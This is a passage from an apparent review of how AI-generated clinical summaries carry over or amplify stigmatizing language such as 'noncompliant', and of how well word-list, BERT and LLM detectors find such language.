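> 46-year-old woman with epilepsy, noncompliant with levetiracetam, admitted after a seizure. Scan normal. Restarted levetiracetam with no further seizures. Tablets will now come by mail.

Every statement in the summary matches the note. The summary leaves out "claims", which is an improvement, but "noncompliant" has moved into the opening sentence and is now one word in 25 instead of one in 77. The summary also leaves out the bus route, so the mailed tablets, which solved a transport problem in the note, now look like a precaution against a patient who can't be relied on to take her medicine.

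Part of the problem is that labels are shorter than explanations. "Noncompliant" is one word and the explanation about the bus is 17, so a model that has to cut two thirds of a text can save far more space by dropping the explanation. The 2025 rubric partly rewards this, because its top score for succinctness goes to summaries that make every assertion in the fewest possible words. Its thoroughness score penalizes omissions most heavily when the missing detail would prompt the next clinician to act. Since the pharmacy has already agreed to mail the tablets, a reviewer could reasonably treat the bus route as background and deduct at most one point out of five for leaving it out.

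Real summaries are often compressed more than the invented one. In the study behind the rubric, the combined notes for each patient had a median of 2,971 words and the generated summaries had a median of 328.5, so a label that survives takes up about nine times as large a share of the text. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize single emergency notes with a median of about 802 words. The summaries had a median of 235 words, so a surviving label's share would be about 3.4 times as large. These ratios don't account for position, and a label in the first line probably matters more to a reader than the same label in the last.

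Some evidence suggests that models lose the kind of detail that would explain a label. Williams and colleagues found that 10% of the GPT-4 summaries left out something relevant from the history of the patient's complaint, where a doctor would usually record why someone had missed doses. In the 2025 study, physicians rated summaries as less thorough when the source notes were longer (a correlation of −0.31). Neither result is about stigmatizing language, though. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would take notes that contain both a label and its explanation and count how often each appears in the summary.

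The loss can become permanent. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that clinicians copy stigmatizing terms from one note into the next, where many colleagues see them. A generated summary that enters the record can spread a term in the same way. If another model later summarizes only recent documents, its input may include "noncompliant with levetiracetam" with no mention of the bus, and no model could restore the explanation from that input.

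### Stigmatizing language in the reasoning of 107 models

The largest study to compare models' wording with the notes they read is a preprint that Yang, Gu and colleagues posted on medRxiv, a server for medical papers, in August 2026. According to Yesil Science's digest of the preprint, *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026), the team ran 107 language models on 35 tasks that use real clinical data, for a total of 3,745 model-task pairs. The team then used language-processing software that psychiatrists had validated to search the models' reasoning steps (the text a model writes on the way to an answer) for judgmental or stereotyping terms.

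The stigma rate ranged from 0% to 33.33%, and 84.06% of the pairs contained at least some stigmatizing terms. Those figures sound alarming, but the average rates that Yesil Science reports for different kinds of model are all around 2%:

| Models compared | Stigma rates |
|---|---|
| Medical / general | 1.80% / 2.00% |
| Open-source / proprietary | 1.97% / 1.60% |
| Reasoning / non-reasoning | 2.35% / 1.70% |

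The 84% and the 2% may well describe the same situation. The digest doesn't define the stigma rate, but if it is the share of a model's outputs on a task that contain a stigmatizing term, a model with a 2% rate would have about an 87% chance of using such a term at least once in 100 outputs. The maximum of exactly one third suggests that some tasks had few outputs, since it could come from one output in three or five in 15. The averages are therefore a better measure of how common the language was.

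The models amplified the stigmatizing language in the original notes in 19.76% of the pairs, or about 740. If amplification means a higher rate in the output than in the notes, Yesil Science's conclusion that AI "doesn't just copy human flaws, it multiplies them" is true of about one pair in five, and in the rest the rate stayed the same or fell. The result also depends on how the team counted. If a long note contains one stigmatizing term and a short output keeps it, the rate per word rises even though the model added no stigmatizing language. A count per document would show no increase.

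Medical models used stigmatizing language at a slightly lower rate than general models, but the difference wasn't significant. If models mostly picked up this language from clinical training text, medical models should have used it more. The result fits the idea that the notes in the prompt matter more than specialized training. The evidence is weak, however, because many medical models learn from journal articles and exam questions instead of patient notes, and most of them started out as general models.

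Reasoning models had a clearly higher rate of stigmatizing terms than other models, which Yesil Science treats as a paradox. This may be because reasoning models write more and often restate parts of the record, which gives them more chances to repeat a term. Comparing rates per thousand words could give quite a different result.

The team also found a correlation of −0.304 between stigma rates and accuracy on the tasks. This doesn't establish the digest's conclusion that biased language makes a model's clinical reasoning worse. Weaker models may be both less accurate and more likely to use stigmatizing language, or long, complicated notes may lower accuracy and contain more stigmatizing language for models to repeat. The correlation also leaves about 91% of the variation unexplained.

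The absolute rates are only as reliable as the detector, which is described in the digest as "psychiatrist-validated" but with no error rate. The average rate is about 2%, so if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean outputs, about half of the outputs it flagged would be false alarms. In an experiment described in George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026), language models looked for stigmatizing language in notes. Their mistakes were most often in long, dense notes, where they misclassified neutral descriptions of complex illness as judgments. Yang's team may have used a different kind of detector, but a model's reasoning about a complicated patient could be hard for it to classify too. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because a detector's mistakes should affect similar models about equally.

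The rates also don't measure how often stigmatizing terms appear in summaries. The team searched reasoning steps, although Yesil Science's digest is headed "AI models generate biased medical notes", and the digest doesn't give the number of tasks, if any, that asked for a summary. The 35 tasks probably come from BRIDGE, a benchmark of clinical tasks, because the two projects share several authors and Mass General Brigham's *Evaluating AI performance for everyday patient care* lists 107 models on BRIDGE's public leaderboard, the same number as in the preprint. The tasks mentioned in the Mass General Brigham piece are triage, information extraction, diagnosis, prognosis and billing coding, most of which end in a category, a code or a short answer. A term in the reasoning might never reach such an answer, and in many systems the clinician wouldn't see the reasoning.

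Yang's team also tested whether prompts could reduce the problem. The most successful case cut a model's stigma rate by 91.91% with no loss of clinical performance, which would bring a rate of 2% down to about 0.16%. Because that figure is the best result and not a typical one, it doesn't prove the digest's claim that this is a "solvable engineering problem". It is still encouraging, since changing a prompt takes far less work than retraining a model. It remains unclear whether summaries would keep all the facts. A model could diagnose epilepsy correctly with or without the nine missed days, so diagnostic accuracy wouldn't show whether a cleaner summary had left them out.

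### Why a copied term can pass as correct

Researchers usually evaluate generated summaries by comparing them with the source. In the emergency department study, doctors training in emergency medicine checked summaries of 100 visits for inaccuracies (statements that were false or contradicted the original note), hallucinations (invented information) and omissions (relevant information left out). Of GPT-4's summaries, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% contained omissions. Only 33% were free of all three.

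If a summary copied "noncompliant with levetiracetam" from the invented note, the scheme would not count it as an error, because the statement doesn't contradict the note and the model neither invented it nor left it out. If anything, the scheme favors copying. A reviewer who considers missed doses important would mark an omission if the summary dropped "noncompliant" without replacing it, but would have nothing to mark if the summary repeated it. The prompt's instruction, "Do not include any additional information not present in the note", also discourages the model only from introducing such terms, not from copying them.

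In the study by Williams and colleagues, a senior emergency physician rated the harm from each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7, where 1 covers emotional distress or inconvenience and 7 means potential death. The average was 0.57. Labeling a patient unreliable in their medical record could plausibly rate a 1 for distress, and perhaps more if it affected treatment. But the physician rated only what reviewers had already identified as errors, so a stigmatizing term copied accurately from the notes would not have been rated.

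The study offers some indirect evidence about whether models add stigmatizing language that wasn't in the notes. Reviewers sorted the hallucinations into types, and the most common were guesses at words the hospital had redacted for privacy (15 cases) and follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged (11). None of the types was a judgment about the patient's honesty or character. This is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers weren't looking for judgmental wording and may not have counted a harsh paraphrase as a hallucination.

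Other evaluations follow a similar plan. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), whose authors mostly work at the London company Tortus AI, sets out a way to classify errors and assess their harm. It assumes that a summary must be faithful to its source. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), clinicians scored the notes that emergency doctors use to hand over patients for completeness, curation, readability, correctness, usefulness and patient safety. The generated notes averaged 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.90 and 4.50 for physicians' notes. A reviewer could have lowered the curation or safety score because of a slur, but the published averages would not show it.

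Reviews of the field suggest that these studies are more thorough than most. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summarization, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one analyzed risks to patient safety and only two tested their models on data from outside institutions or populations. Half of the studies used data from intensive care, where many patients are too ill to argue or miss appointments. Even a careful count of stigmatizing language in those summaries might therefore not apply to clinics or emergency departments.

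The 2025 rubric is the exception because it covers wording. A copied judgment would still pass its accuracy criterion, because the instructions don't count repeating a clinician's incorrect statement as fabrication or falsification. But the rubric also has separate yes-or-no questions about stigmatizing language in the note and in the summary. Its guidance advises against words such as "insists" and recommends "she is not tolerating oxygen" over "she is refusing to wear oxygen".

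The physicians who tried to answer the first question found it difficult. They all agreed about the notes only 61% of the time, and about the summaries 87%. The summaries may have been easier to judge because they were shorter, or most of them may have contained no stigmatizing language, since raters agree easily when there is nothing to find. The paper reports how often the raters agreed but not how often they answered yes, so it is impossible to tell. By contrast, the pairs of reviewers in the emergency department study initially agreed on more than 90% of their judgments about factual errors, though two people agree more easily than a larger panel.

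The paper doesn't report how often raters answered yes, and the figure wouldn't represent ordinary use anyway, because the team deliberately produced summaries of uneven quality. GPT-4o wrote half of them from a random mix of good and bad instructions, and two smaller models wrote the other half from bad instructions only. The team also excluded psychiatry notes when it selected patients, which may have removed some of the most judgmental text.

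Recording only whether the note and the summary each contain stigmatizing language also doesn't show which terms were carried over. For the epilepsy note, both answers are yes whether the summary keeps "noncompliant" and "claims" or only "noncompliant". They are also both yes if the summary drops both words but introduces a new judgment by calling the patient "difficult".

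## Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical text

Hospitals produce too many notes and summaries for people to check each one for stigmatizing language, so researchers use detectors, which label text as stigmatizing or not. Some detectors are word lists with rules about context, some are classifiers trained on labeled examples, and some are large language models prompted or further trained for the task. Almost all tests of these detectors use notes that clinicians wrote, and none of the studies below measured how well a detector works on generated summaries.

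The word "resistant" shows why the task is hard. These four lines are invented:

- Wound culture grew methicillin-resistant staph.
- Blood pressure resistant to three drugs.
- Patient resistant to insulin.
- Patient resistant to starting insulin.

The lines about the wound and the blood pressure have nothing to do with the patient's behavior. "Patient resistant to insulin" could mean that her body responds weakly to insulin, which is common in type 2 diabetes, or that she doesn't want to take it. "Resistant to starting insulin" is clearly about her attitude, but readers could disagree about whether it blames her.

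### How researchers score detectors

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of stigmatizing passages that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of other passages that it correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correct and false flags, and $TN$ and $FN$ are the numbers of passages that the detector rightly and wrongly leaves unflagged, then

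$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

Many studies report F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. F1 is high only when both are high. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, including "not stigmatizing".

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can be misleading. Walker, Thorne and colleagues (2024), in *CARE-SD*, trained four classifiers to find scare quotes, which are quotation marks that cast doubt on what a patient said. Only 20.7% of their sample sentences contained any. The classifier with the highest accuracy (79%) found no scare quotes (a recall of zero).

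### Word lists and context rules

A search for "resist" would flag all four invented lines. A developer could add a rule to ignore the word when it is next to a drug name, which would remove the methicillin line. But that rule would also remove "Patient resistant to insulin", even if the writer meant that she was unwilling to take it. A rule that counts the word only when it describes the patient, like Weiner and colleagues' rules for "alcoholic" and "user", would flag that line even if the writer meant her body's response.

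Choosing which words to search for involves a similar trade-off. Walker and colleagues started with 18 words for stigmatizing labels and six for doubt, then expanded the lists to 127 and 58 with suggestions from a word-similarity model and GPT-3.5. They also dropped "difficult", "aggressive", "dramatic" and other words that mostly described illnesses or situations. This reduced false alarms, but a search with the list no longer finds "difficult patient".

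Most matches were still not stigmatizing. The team labeled 1,000 matching sentences of each type from MIMIC-III and judged 43.9% of the label matches and 31.0% of the doubt matches to be stigmatizing. A count of matches would therefore have been more than twice the number of stigmatizing labels and about three times the number of stigmatizing expressions of doubt.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier can learn from labeled examples which keyword matches are harmless. Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues built one of the main datasets for this in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records* (2023). They searched MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for 89 terms and labeled 5,043 of the matches, using up to ten words on each side as context. They also labeled 5,201 matches in progress notes from Johns Hopkins. They trained separate classifiers for doubt and stubbornness, compliance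 with treatment, and descriptions of the patient's behavior or appearance.

The simplest classifiers in the study that use context are logistic regressions, which give each word a weight and add the weights up:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{stigmatizing})}{1 - P(\text{stigmatizing})} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ measures how prominently word $i$ appears in the passage, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. (This formula is for two labels, and the version for three or four works similarly.) With enough examples of "resistant", training would probably give "culture" a negative weight and "refuses" a positive one. But this method ignores word order, and the nearby words in "Patient resistant to insulin" fit both meanings.

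BERT does better because its numerical representation of "resistant" depends on the words around it and their order. Harrigian and colleagues got their best results by classifying the representation of the matched term itself, which suggests that the task is mostly to work out which sense of a word the writer intended.

Context helps more with some types of language than others. On the MIMIC data, a method that ignored context and gave each term its most common label had a macro F1 of 0.55 for doubt and stubbornness, 0.73 for compliance and 0.83 for descriptions. Clinical BERT scored 0.78, 0.92 and 0.86 on the same categories. A term list can therefore identify negative descriptions almost as well as Clinical BERT, but it does much worse with words like "claims". A BERT model trained on general text performed about as well as Clinical BERT, so training on medical text seems to matter little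 here.

Every score fell by between 3 and 8 points out of 100 when the team trained the classifiers on one hospital's notes and tested them on the other's. Classifiers trained at Johns Hopkins made mistakes on MIMIC passages about relatives, who appear more often in those notes because intensive care patients often can't speak for themselves. These classifiers also made mistakes on psychiatric notes in which patients described their own behavior.

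The ten-word limit can also cut off the explanation for a label. In the epilepsy note from the previous section, the ten words after "Noncompliant" end at "because the city", just before the canceled bus route. The missing reason matters because Walker and colleagues treated "noncompliant" as stigmatizing mainly when it labeled the patient, and not when the note gave a reason such as lack of money. Their best classifier for stigmatizing labels had 75% precision and 84% recall, and their best for doubt had 86% precision and 71% recall. For scare quotes, the classifier with the highest recall found only 30%, so doubt expressed this way, as in "still a 10", remains very hard to detect.

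Some types of stigmatizing language are so rare that it is hard to find enough examples. In *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes*, Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2024) used 250 labeled passages to search for others with similar meanings. They accepted 502 of the 1,250 results, and adding these to the training data raised the average F1 of five classifiers from 0.68 to 0.75. Clinical BERT did best, at 0.78. The test set also included passages from the search, so some of the gain may have come from test examples being similar to training examples.

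In a follow-up, *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2026), 64 of the 93 closest matches were correct, but only two of seven were correct for language portraying a patient as difficult.

### Prompted and fine-tuned language models

A large language model can label text with few or no examples. It could also use the rest of the note to interpret an ambiguous phrase such as "Patient resistant to insulin". A very high insulin dose would suggest that the writer meant the patient's body responds poorly to insulin, rather than that the patient is unwilling to take it.

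Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, tested this on the same 5,043 MIMIC-IV passages. They merged the original labels into "stigmatizing" and "not stigmatizing", with 64.4% of the passages in the first group. A detector that labeled every passage stigmatizing would therefore have an F1 of about 0.78. The "not stigmatizing" group also includes 648 passages originally labeled positive, which are probably easy to tell apart from stigmatizing ones.

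Asking a bare yes-or-no question gave an average F1 of 0.746 across five models, which is worse than always answering "yes". The best prompt, which averaged 0.838, listed five features of stigmatizing language, such as questioning credibility, and asked whether a particular word in the passage was stigmatizing. With 32 labeled examples added to this prompt, Llama-3-8B reached 0.901. RoBERTa, a BERT-style classifier trained on 3,543 passages, reached 0.931. Llama's precision was about 86%, but because so many passages in the data were stigmatizing, this means it wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the others.

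*Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language in Clinical Notes* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) recommends fine-tuning over prompting. Three clinicians labeled 1,015 passages from obstetric notes in New York as stigmatizing, privileging (favorable) or neutral. Llama-3.3-70B had a macro F1 of 0.34 when given only the passage, which is close to guessing. Naming the word to judge raised the score to 0.78, and better instructions with examples raised it to 0.84. GatorTron, a much smaller model pretrained on clinical text, reached 0.96 after fine-tuning on about 600 labeled passages.

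The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, training on labeled passages gives the best scores, and a good prompt comes fairly close. Telling the model which word to judge also seems to help a great deal. Landi and colleagues tested that change on its own, while Chen and colleagues' best prompt combined it with the list of features.

GatorTron's score fell to 0.66 on 275 MIMIC-IV passages from a mix of specialties, a drop of 31%, although the abstract gives 44%. Landi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences between specialties. In the obstetric notes, "difficult" could describe an "extraction" (a way of delivering a baby), while in MIMIC-IV it described a "difficult historian" (a patient who struggles to give a clear medical history).

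Specialty probably matters, but the hospital and the mix of words also changed. The team sampled obstetric passages at random but took five MIMIC passages for each of 55 terms, and 13 of those terms matched only in the MIMIC passages. The test can't show how much each difference contributed to the drop.

Prompting was much less reliable in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, in which Xavier, Carrington and Lambert tested two small Llama models on 3,643 hospital notes. Human reviewers had labeled 48.9% of the notes as stigmatizing. The prompts didn't tell the models which word to judge. The table shows the results at the lowest of the three temperatures tested (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

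| Model | Examples in prompt | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | None | 2.0% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3B | Six | 28.9% | 94.2% | 62.3% |
| Llama 8B | None | 15.2% | 98.3% | 57.6% |
| Llama 8B | Six | 94.1% | 47.4% | 70.2% |

Without examples, both models labeled almost every note "not stigmatizing". With six examples, the 8B model flagged most notes, including more than half of the harmless ones. Temperature mattered much less, changing accuracy by at most three percentage points for any combination of model and prompt. A reasoning model of similar size reached only about 60% accuracy on a subset of 300 notes.

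Xavier and colleagues also report higher accuracy for emergency department notes (69.4%) than for plan-of-care notes (55.8%), and suggest that differences in structure and formality may explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that the models usually answered "not stigmatizing", which was correct more often for emergency notes because 33% of them were stigmatizing, compared with 60% of plan-of-care notes. Across all the settings, recall and specificity were similar for every type of note, at 35% to 39% and 83% to 87% respectively.

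The highest accuracy, 97.2%, comes from *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, by Sethi and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to detect stigmatizing language about substance use in whole notes from MIMIC-III. The model had a macro F1 of 0.970, compared with 0.890 for a prompt that included guidelines on language and 0.680 for a keyword search.

That keyword search was unusually weak. It split notes at spaces and checked one word at a time, so it probably missed phrases and words next to punctuation. The team had built the dataset by searching for listed terms, and repeating that original search would classify about 95% of the notes correctly. The only errors would be the 4,089 of 77,104 notes that contained a listed term but were not stigmatizing.

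The fine-tuned model's main advantage is in notes where a listed term may be harmless, such as a note describing a "junky" cough. Its macro F1 was 0.896 on notes with listed terms, compared with 0.690 for the prompted model. The keyword search took less than a thousandth of a second per note, while the fine-tuned model took 4.8 seconds. At that speed, it would take about a month to process the 546,309 notes in Weiner and colleagues' study one at a time.

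All the prompted models in these studies are open models released by early 2025, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues couldn't use cloud models such as GPT-4 because the MIMIC data agreement forbids sharing notes with outside companies. Today's leading models might do considerably better with a prompt alone, so the advantage of fine-tuning may have shrunk.

### Why most flags can be wrong

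Suppose 2.5% of notes contain stigmatizing language, as Himmelstein and colleagues found, and a detector has 95% recall and 95% specificity. Among 10,000 notes, 250 are stigmatizing, and the detector flags about 238 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,750 notes, or about 488. About one in three of its 726 flags is therefore correct.

For a share $\pi$ of stigmatizing notes, the general formula is

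$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \pi}{\text{recall} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}.$$

Most researchers test detectors on text with far more stigmatizing language than ordinary notes contain. The last column of the table shows the precision that a single hypothetical detector would have on each study's data.

| Study and text | Share stigmatizing | Best reported result | Precision at 95% recall and specificity |
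|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MIMIC-IV passages | 64.4% | F1 0.931 | 97% |
| Xavier and colleagues, hospital notes | 48.9% | Accuracy 70.2% | 95% |
| Sethi and colleagues, MIMIC-III test notes | 45.9% | Accuracy 97.2% | 94% |
| Walker and colleagues, sentences with possible labels | 43.9% | Accuracy 81% | 94% |
| Landi and colleagues, obstetric passages | 18.7% | Macro F1 0.96 | 81% |
| Sethi and colleagues, all notes from a second hospital system | 0.72% | Macro F1 0.759 | 12% |

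Sethi and colleagues' model reached 97.9% accuracy at a second hospital system, the University of Wisconsin, on a subset in which half of the notes were stigmatizing. On all 288,130 notes, however, its macro F1 was 0.759, down from 0.978 on the subset. If recall was about 97% in both tests, the lower score implies about 2,000 correct flags and 3,600 false ones, so only about 36% of the flags were correct even though specificity was nearly 99%.

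Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the team counted notes without a listed term as harmless. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 of these alarms from the MIMIC test and found stigmatizing language in 10.

Searching for listed terms first reduces the share of flags that are wrong. If the hypothetical detector were run only on sentences that matched Walker and colleagues' list of labels, about 94% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss any stigmatizing sentence without a listed term.

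A detector that is right in one of every three flags may be accurate enough to choose notes for a person to review, but probably not to alert clinicians as they write. Chen and colleagues warn that clinicians may leave out relevant details to avoid triggering a detector.

Researchers who only want to know how common stigmatizing language is can correct for the errors with

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

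In the example above, the detector flags 7.25% of notes, and the formula correctly gives 2.5%. But the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the assumed specificity. If the true specificity were 94% and the researchers assumed 95%, they would estimate 3.6% instead of 2.5%.

### Errors by sex, age and race

A detector that misses more stigmatizing language about one group makes that group's notes look fairer than they are. Chen and colleagues compared errors across groups in the MIMIC-IV data. They used the difference between men and women for sex, and the largest difference between any group and the median group for age and race. The table shows these gaps in percentage points, averaged across models, with ranges covering prompts with different numbers of examples. The false positive rate is the share of harmless passages that a detector flags.

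| Measure and type of detector | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, fine-tuned classifiers | 3.7 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Recall, prompted models | 0.5–0.7 | 0.6–1.0 | 0.9–1.3 |
| False positive rate, fine-tuned classifiers | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| False positive rate, prompted models | 0.5–0.8 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.1–1.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that prompted models are fairer, and suggest that fine-tuned classifiers pick up imbalances in their training data. This is plausible for age, because 72.2% of passages about patients aged 26 to 50 in the dataset were stigmatizing, compared with 55.1% of those about patients over 75, and a classifier could learn to associate signs of age with the label. RoBERTa had the largest gap in recall between age groups, at 10.8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

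The results for race are much less certain. Only 69 of the stigmatizing passages are about Asian patients, so chance would typically shift the measured recall for that group by about four points. The fine-tuned classifiers' average gap of 4.6 points could therefore be noise. The prompted models' gaps of about one point are surprisingly small for a group of this size, and another team should check them on more data.

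Gaps of this size could distort comparisons between patient groups. If a detector found 91% of stigmatizing notes in one group and 80% in another, equal rates would appear to differ by about 12%. That is less than the 27% difference between Black and White patients that Himmelstein and colleagues reported, but it is enough to create a false difference or hide a smaller real one.

Harrigian and colleagues asked whether the same terms have different meanings in notes about different racial groups. They tried to predict patients' race from BERT's representations of the terms in the Johns Hopkins notes. The predictions were no better than predictions from simple facts such as the term itself and the medical specialty. This suggests that clinicians mean much the same thing by the terms for each racial group, even if they use them more often for some, so a separate detector for each group may not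 be necessary.

### Who decides what counts as stigmatizing

Every score above measures agreement with labels that people chose, and those people don't always agree. Scroggins and colleagues report that their annotators initially agreed on 72% of judgments across 1,771 obstetric notes. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.4. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

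where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this case chance alone would produce agreement of about 53%.

Other teams report much higher agreement. Walker and colleagues' annotators agreed on 87% of sentences, with kappas of 0.73 and 0.74, and Harrigian and colleagues report kappas above 0.75. Those annotators judged short passages around a listed term, while the obstetric team had to find stigmatizing language in whole notes. When the obstetric team later judged passages its search had already found, kappa rose to 0.71. Agreement may therefore be higher partly because judging a preselected passage is easier than searching a whole note.

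Harrigian and colleagues used a single annotator for later rounds of MIMIC labeling because annotator agreement was high. Chen and colleagues describe every passage in that dataset as having two independent labels, which makes the labels sound more reliable than they are.

Teams also define stigmatizing language differently. Weiner and colleagues' software does not flag "alcoholic cirrhosis", but Sethi and colleagues count the phrase as stigmatizing. It appears in 445 notes in their Wisconsin data, equal to about a fifth of the number of notes they labeled stigmatizing there. Their model probably learned the phrase from the labels, since it was the third most common stigmatizing term in their MIMIC data, although they present it as an example of new language that the model found beyond the guidelines.

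Scroggins and colleagues use a particularly broad definition. Their examples of stigmatizing language include "Patient is a 32yo Dominican unmarried unemployed female" and "reports nurturing marriage", which they classify as a sign of privilege. Neither example blames, doubts or disparages the patient, although listing someone's ethnicity, marital status and employment can invite stereotypes. A detector trained on these labels therefore detects something broader than stigmatizing language as defined here.

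Patients may see the same words differently. Landi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect only clinicians' views, and the annotators in the other studies were also clinicians or researchers. "Resistant to starting insulin" might seem neutral to a doctor but accusatory to the patient. Walker and colleagues' rules generally treat "refusing" as acceptable when it refers to a specific treatment and as stigmatizing when it refers vaguely to care, but a patient might object to both uses.

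Patients would not all give the same answer either. Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter (2025) point out in *From Context to Care*, a commentary on Chen and colleagues' work, that people within the same community can prefer different language. Their example is a note that mentions a patient's use of tobacco in cultural ceremonies and then records that a clinician warned her about smoking. The note contains no insulting words, but some readers would feel that it treats the ceremony as a bad habit. Researchers could have both patients and clinicians label the same passages and report a detector's agreement with each group separately.

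### Using these detectors on generated summaries

Chen and colleagues suggest using their detector to screen AI-written notes, but they didn't test it on any, and good results on clinicians' notes may not transfer. Harrigian and colleagues' scores fell even between two hospitals, and generated text may differ more from clinicians' notes than one hospital's notes do from another's.

A detector that starts with a word list misses a reworded judgment unless the new phrase is also on the list. A language model that reads the whole summary could flag the judgment, but nobody has published such a model's recall or specificity on generated summaries. Without those figures, researchers can't correct for the model's errors when they estimate how common stigmatizing language is in summaries.

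Comparing a summary with its source note is also difficult because the two differ so much in length. For long notes, the best prompted setup in Sethi and colleagues' study split the text into segments of 1,000 tokens and flagged the whole note if any segment was stigmatizing. A patient's notes of about 3,000 words, the typical length in the 2025 study of summary quality, would fill about five segments, while the summary would fit in one. If specificity were 95% for each segment and the errors were independent, the detector would wrongly flag 23% of harmless notes but only 5% of harmless summaries. Summarizing would then seem to reduce stigmatizing language sharply even if the notes had contained none. To avoid this, researchers could have people label random samples of both notes and summaries, including text the detector didn't flag, and estimate the detector's error rates separately for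 each.

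## Measuring carry-over and comparing it across demographic groups

Researchers would have to decide what to count even if they had a perfect detector. A summary can contain fewer stigmatizing terms than its source note, yet those terms can make up a larger share of its words. A model can also treat every patient's notes alike and still produce summaries that stigmatize one group twice as often as another, because the source notes already differ between the groups.

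### Three measures for a note and its summary

There are no standard measures of stigmatizing language in summaries, so these are working definitions:

- The carry-over rate is the share of stigmatizing terms in the source notes that survive in the summaries.
- The introduction rate is the share of summaries with at least one stigmatizing term that has no counterpart in the source.
- The density ratio is the number of stigmatizing terms per 1,000 words of summary, divided by the same figure for the source.

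The invented epilepsy note has 77 words and two stigmatizing terms, "noncompliant" and "claims". Its 25-word summary keeps only "noncompliant", so the carry-over rate is 50%, and the model has introduced no new stigmatizing terms. But the density of stigmatizing terms rises from 26 per 1,000 words in the note to 40 in the summary, a ratio of 1.54. If the summary also ended with "Difficult with staff overnight", the carry-over rate would still be 50%, but the summary would count toward the introduction rate and the density ratio would be about 2.7.

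If $S$ is the number of terms in the source, $C$ the number that survive and $I$ the number that the model adds, then

$$\text{density ratio} = \frac{C + I}{S} \times \frac{\text{words in the source}}{\text{words in the summary}}.$$

The density ratio therefore depends heavily on how much the model shortens the text. When summaries are about nine times shorter than the notes, as in the 2025 study of summary quality, the ratio is above 1 whenever the summaries keep more than 11% of the terms. A model could delete 85% of the stigmatizing terms and still seem to amplify them. The carry-over rate better measures what the model did with the terms, while the density ratio may be closer to what a reader notices.

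Researchers also need a rule for counting repeated terms. If a note contains "noncompliant" three times and the summary contains it once, the carry-over rate is 33% by mentions and 100% by distinct terms.

*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* counted both the stigmatizing terms that clinicians removed from AI drafts and those they introduced. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) did something similar for facts of every kind. Small open models rephrased MIMIC notes, and Gemini 2.5 then split a sample of the originals and rewrites into single claims and checked which claims the other text supported. Recall was the share of the original's claims that the rewrite supported, which has the same form as the carry-over rate. Precision was the share of the rewrite's claims that the original supported,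 so one minus precision is the share of the rewrite's claims that were introduced.

Checking claims instead of words could also count a reworded judgment, such as "failed to take her medication as directed", as surviving.

Recall of ordinary facts provides a baseline for the carry-over of stigmatizing terms. Llama-3.1-8B had a recall of 0.59 overall, but only 0.31 on notes of more than 2,000 words. Mistral-7B had 0.81 overall and 0.72 on the long notes. If half of the stigmatizing terms in long notes survived, Llama would have kept them more often than other facts, and Mistral less often. Rephrasing the notes in chunks of about 150 words raised Llama's recall to 0.79 but lowered its precision from 0.90 to 0.87. A system that splits notes this way might therefore carry over more stigmatizing terms and also add more that weren't in the original note, but nobody has tested this.

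The density ratio has one more problem, which is that it divides by zero when a note contains no stigmatizing terms. A study of interviews about people's lives offers a way around this. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, measured how often each interview and its summary used words linked to various psychological themes, adjusted for length. For a density $d$ in the source and $d'$ in the summary, their score is

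$$\frac{2(d' - d)}{d' + d},$$

or zero if neither text contains any such words. It ranges from −2, when every term disappears, to 2, when all the terms are new. The epilepsy summary would score 0.43. The drawback is that a summary of a clean note scores 2 whether it introduces one stigmatizing term or ten. Most scores in the study rose regardless of the interviewee's group, perhaps because summaries pack more information into fewer words, so a rise isn't evidence of bias unless it differs between groups.

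### How equal treatment can leave unequal summaries

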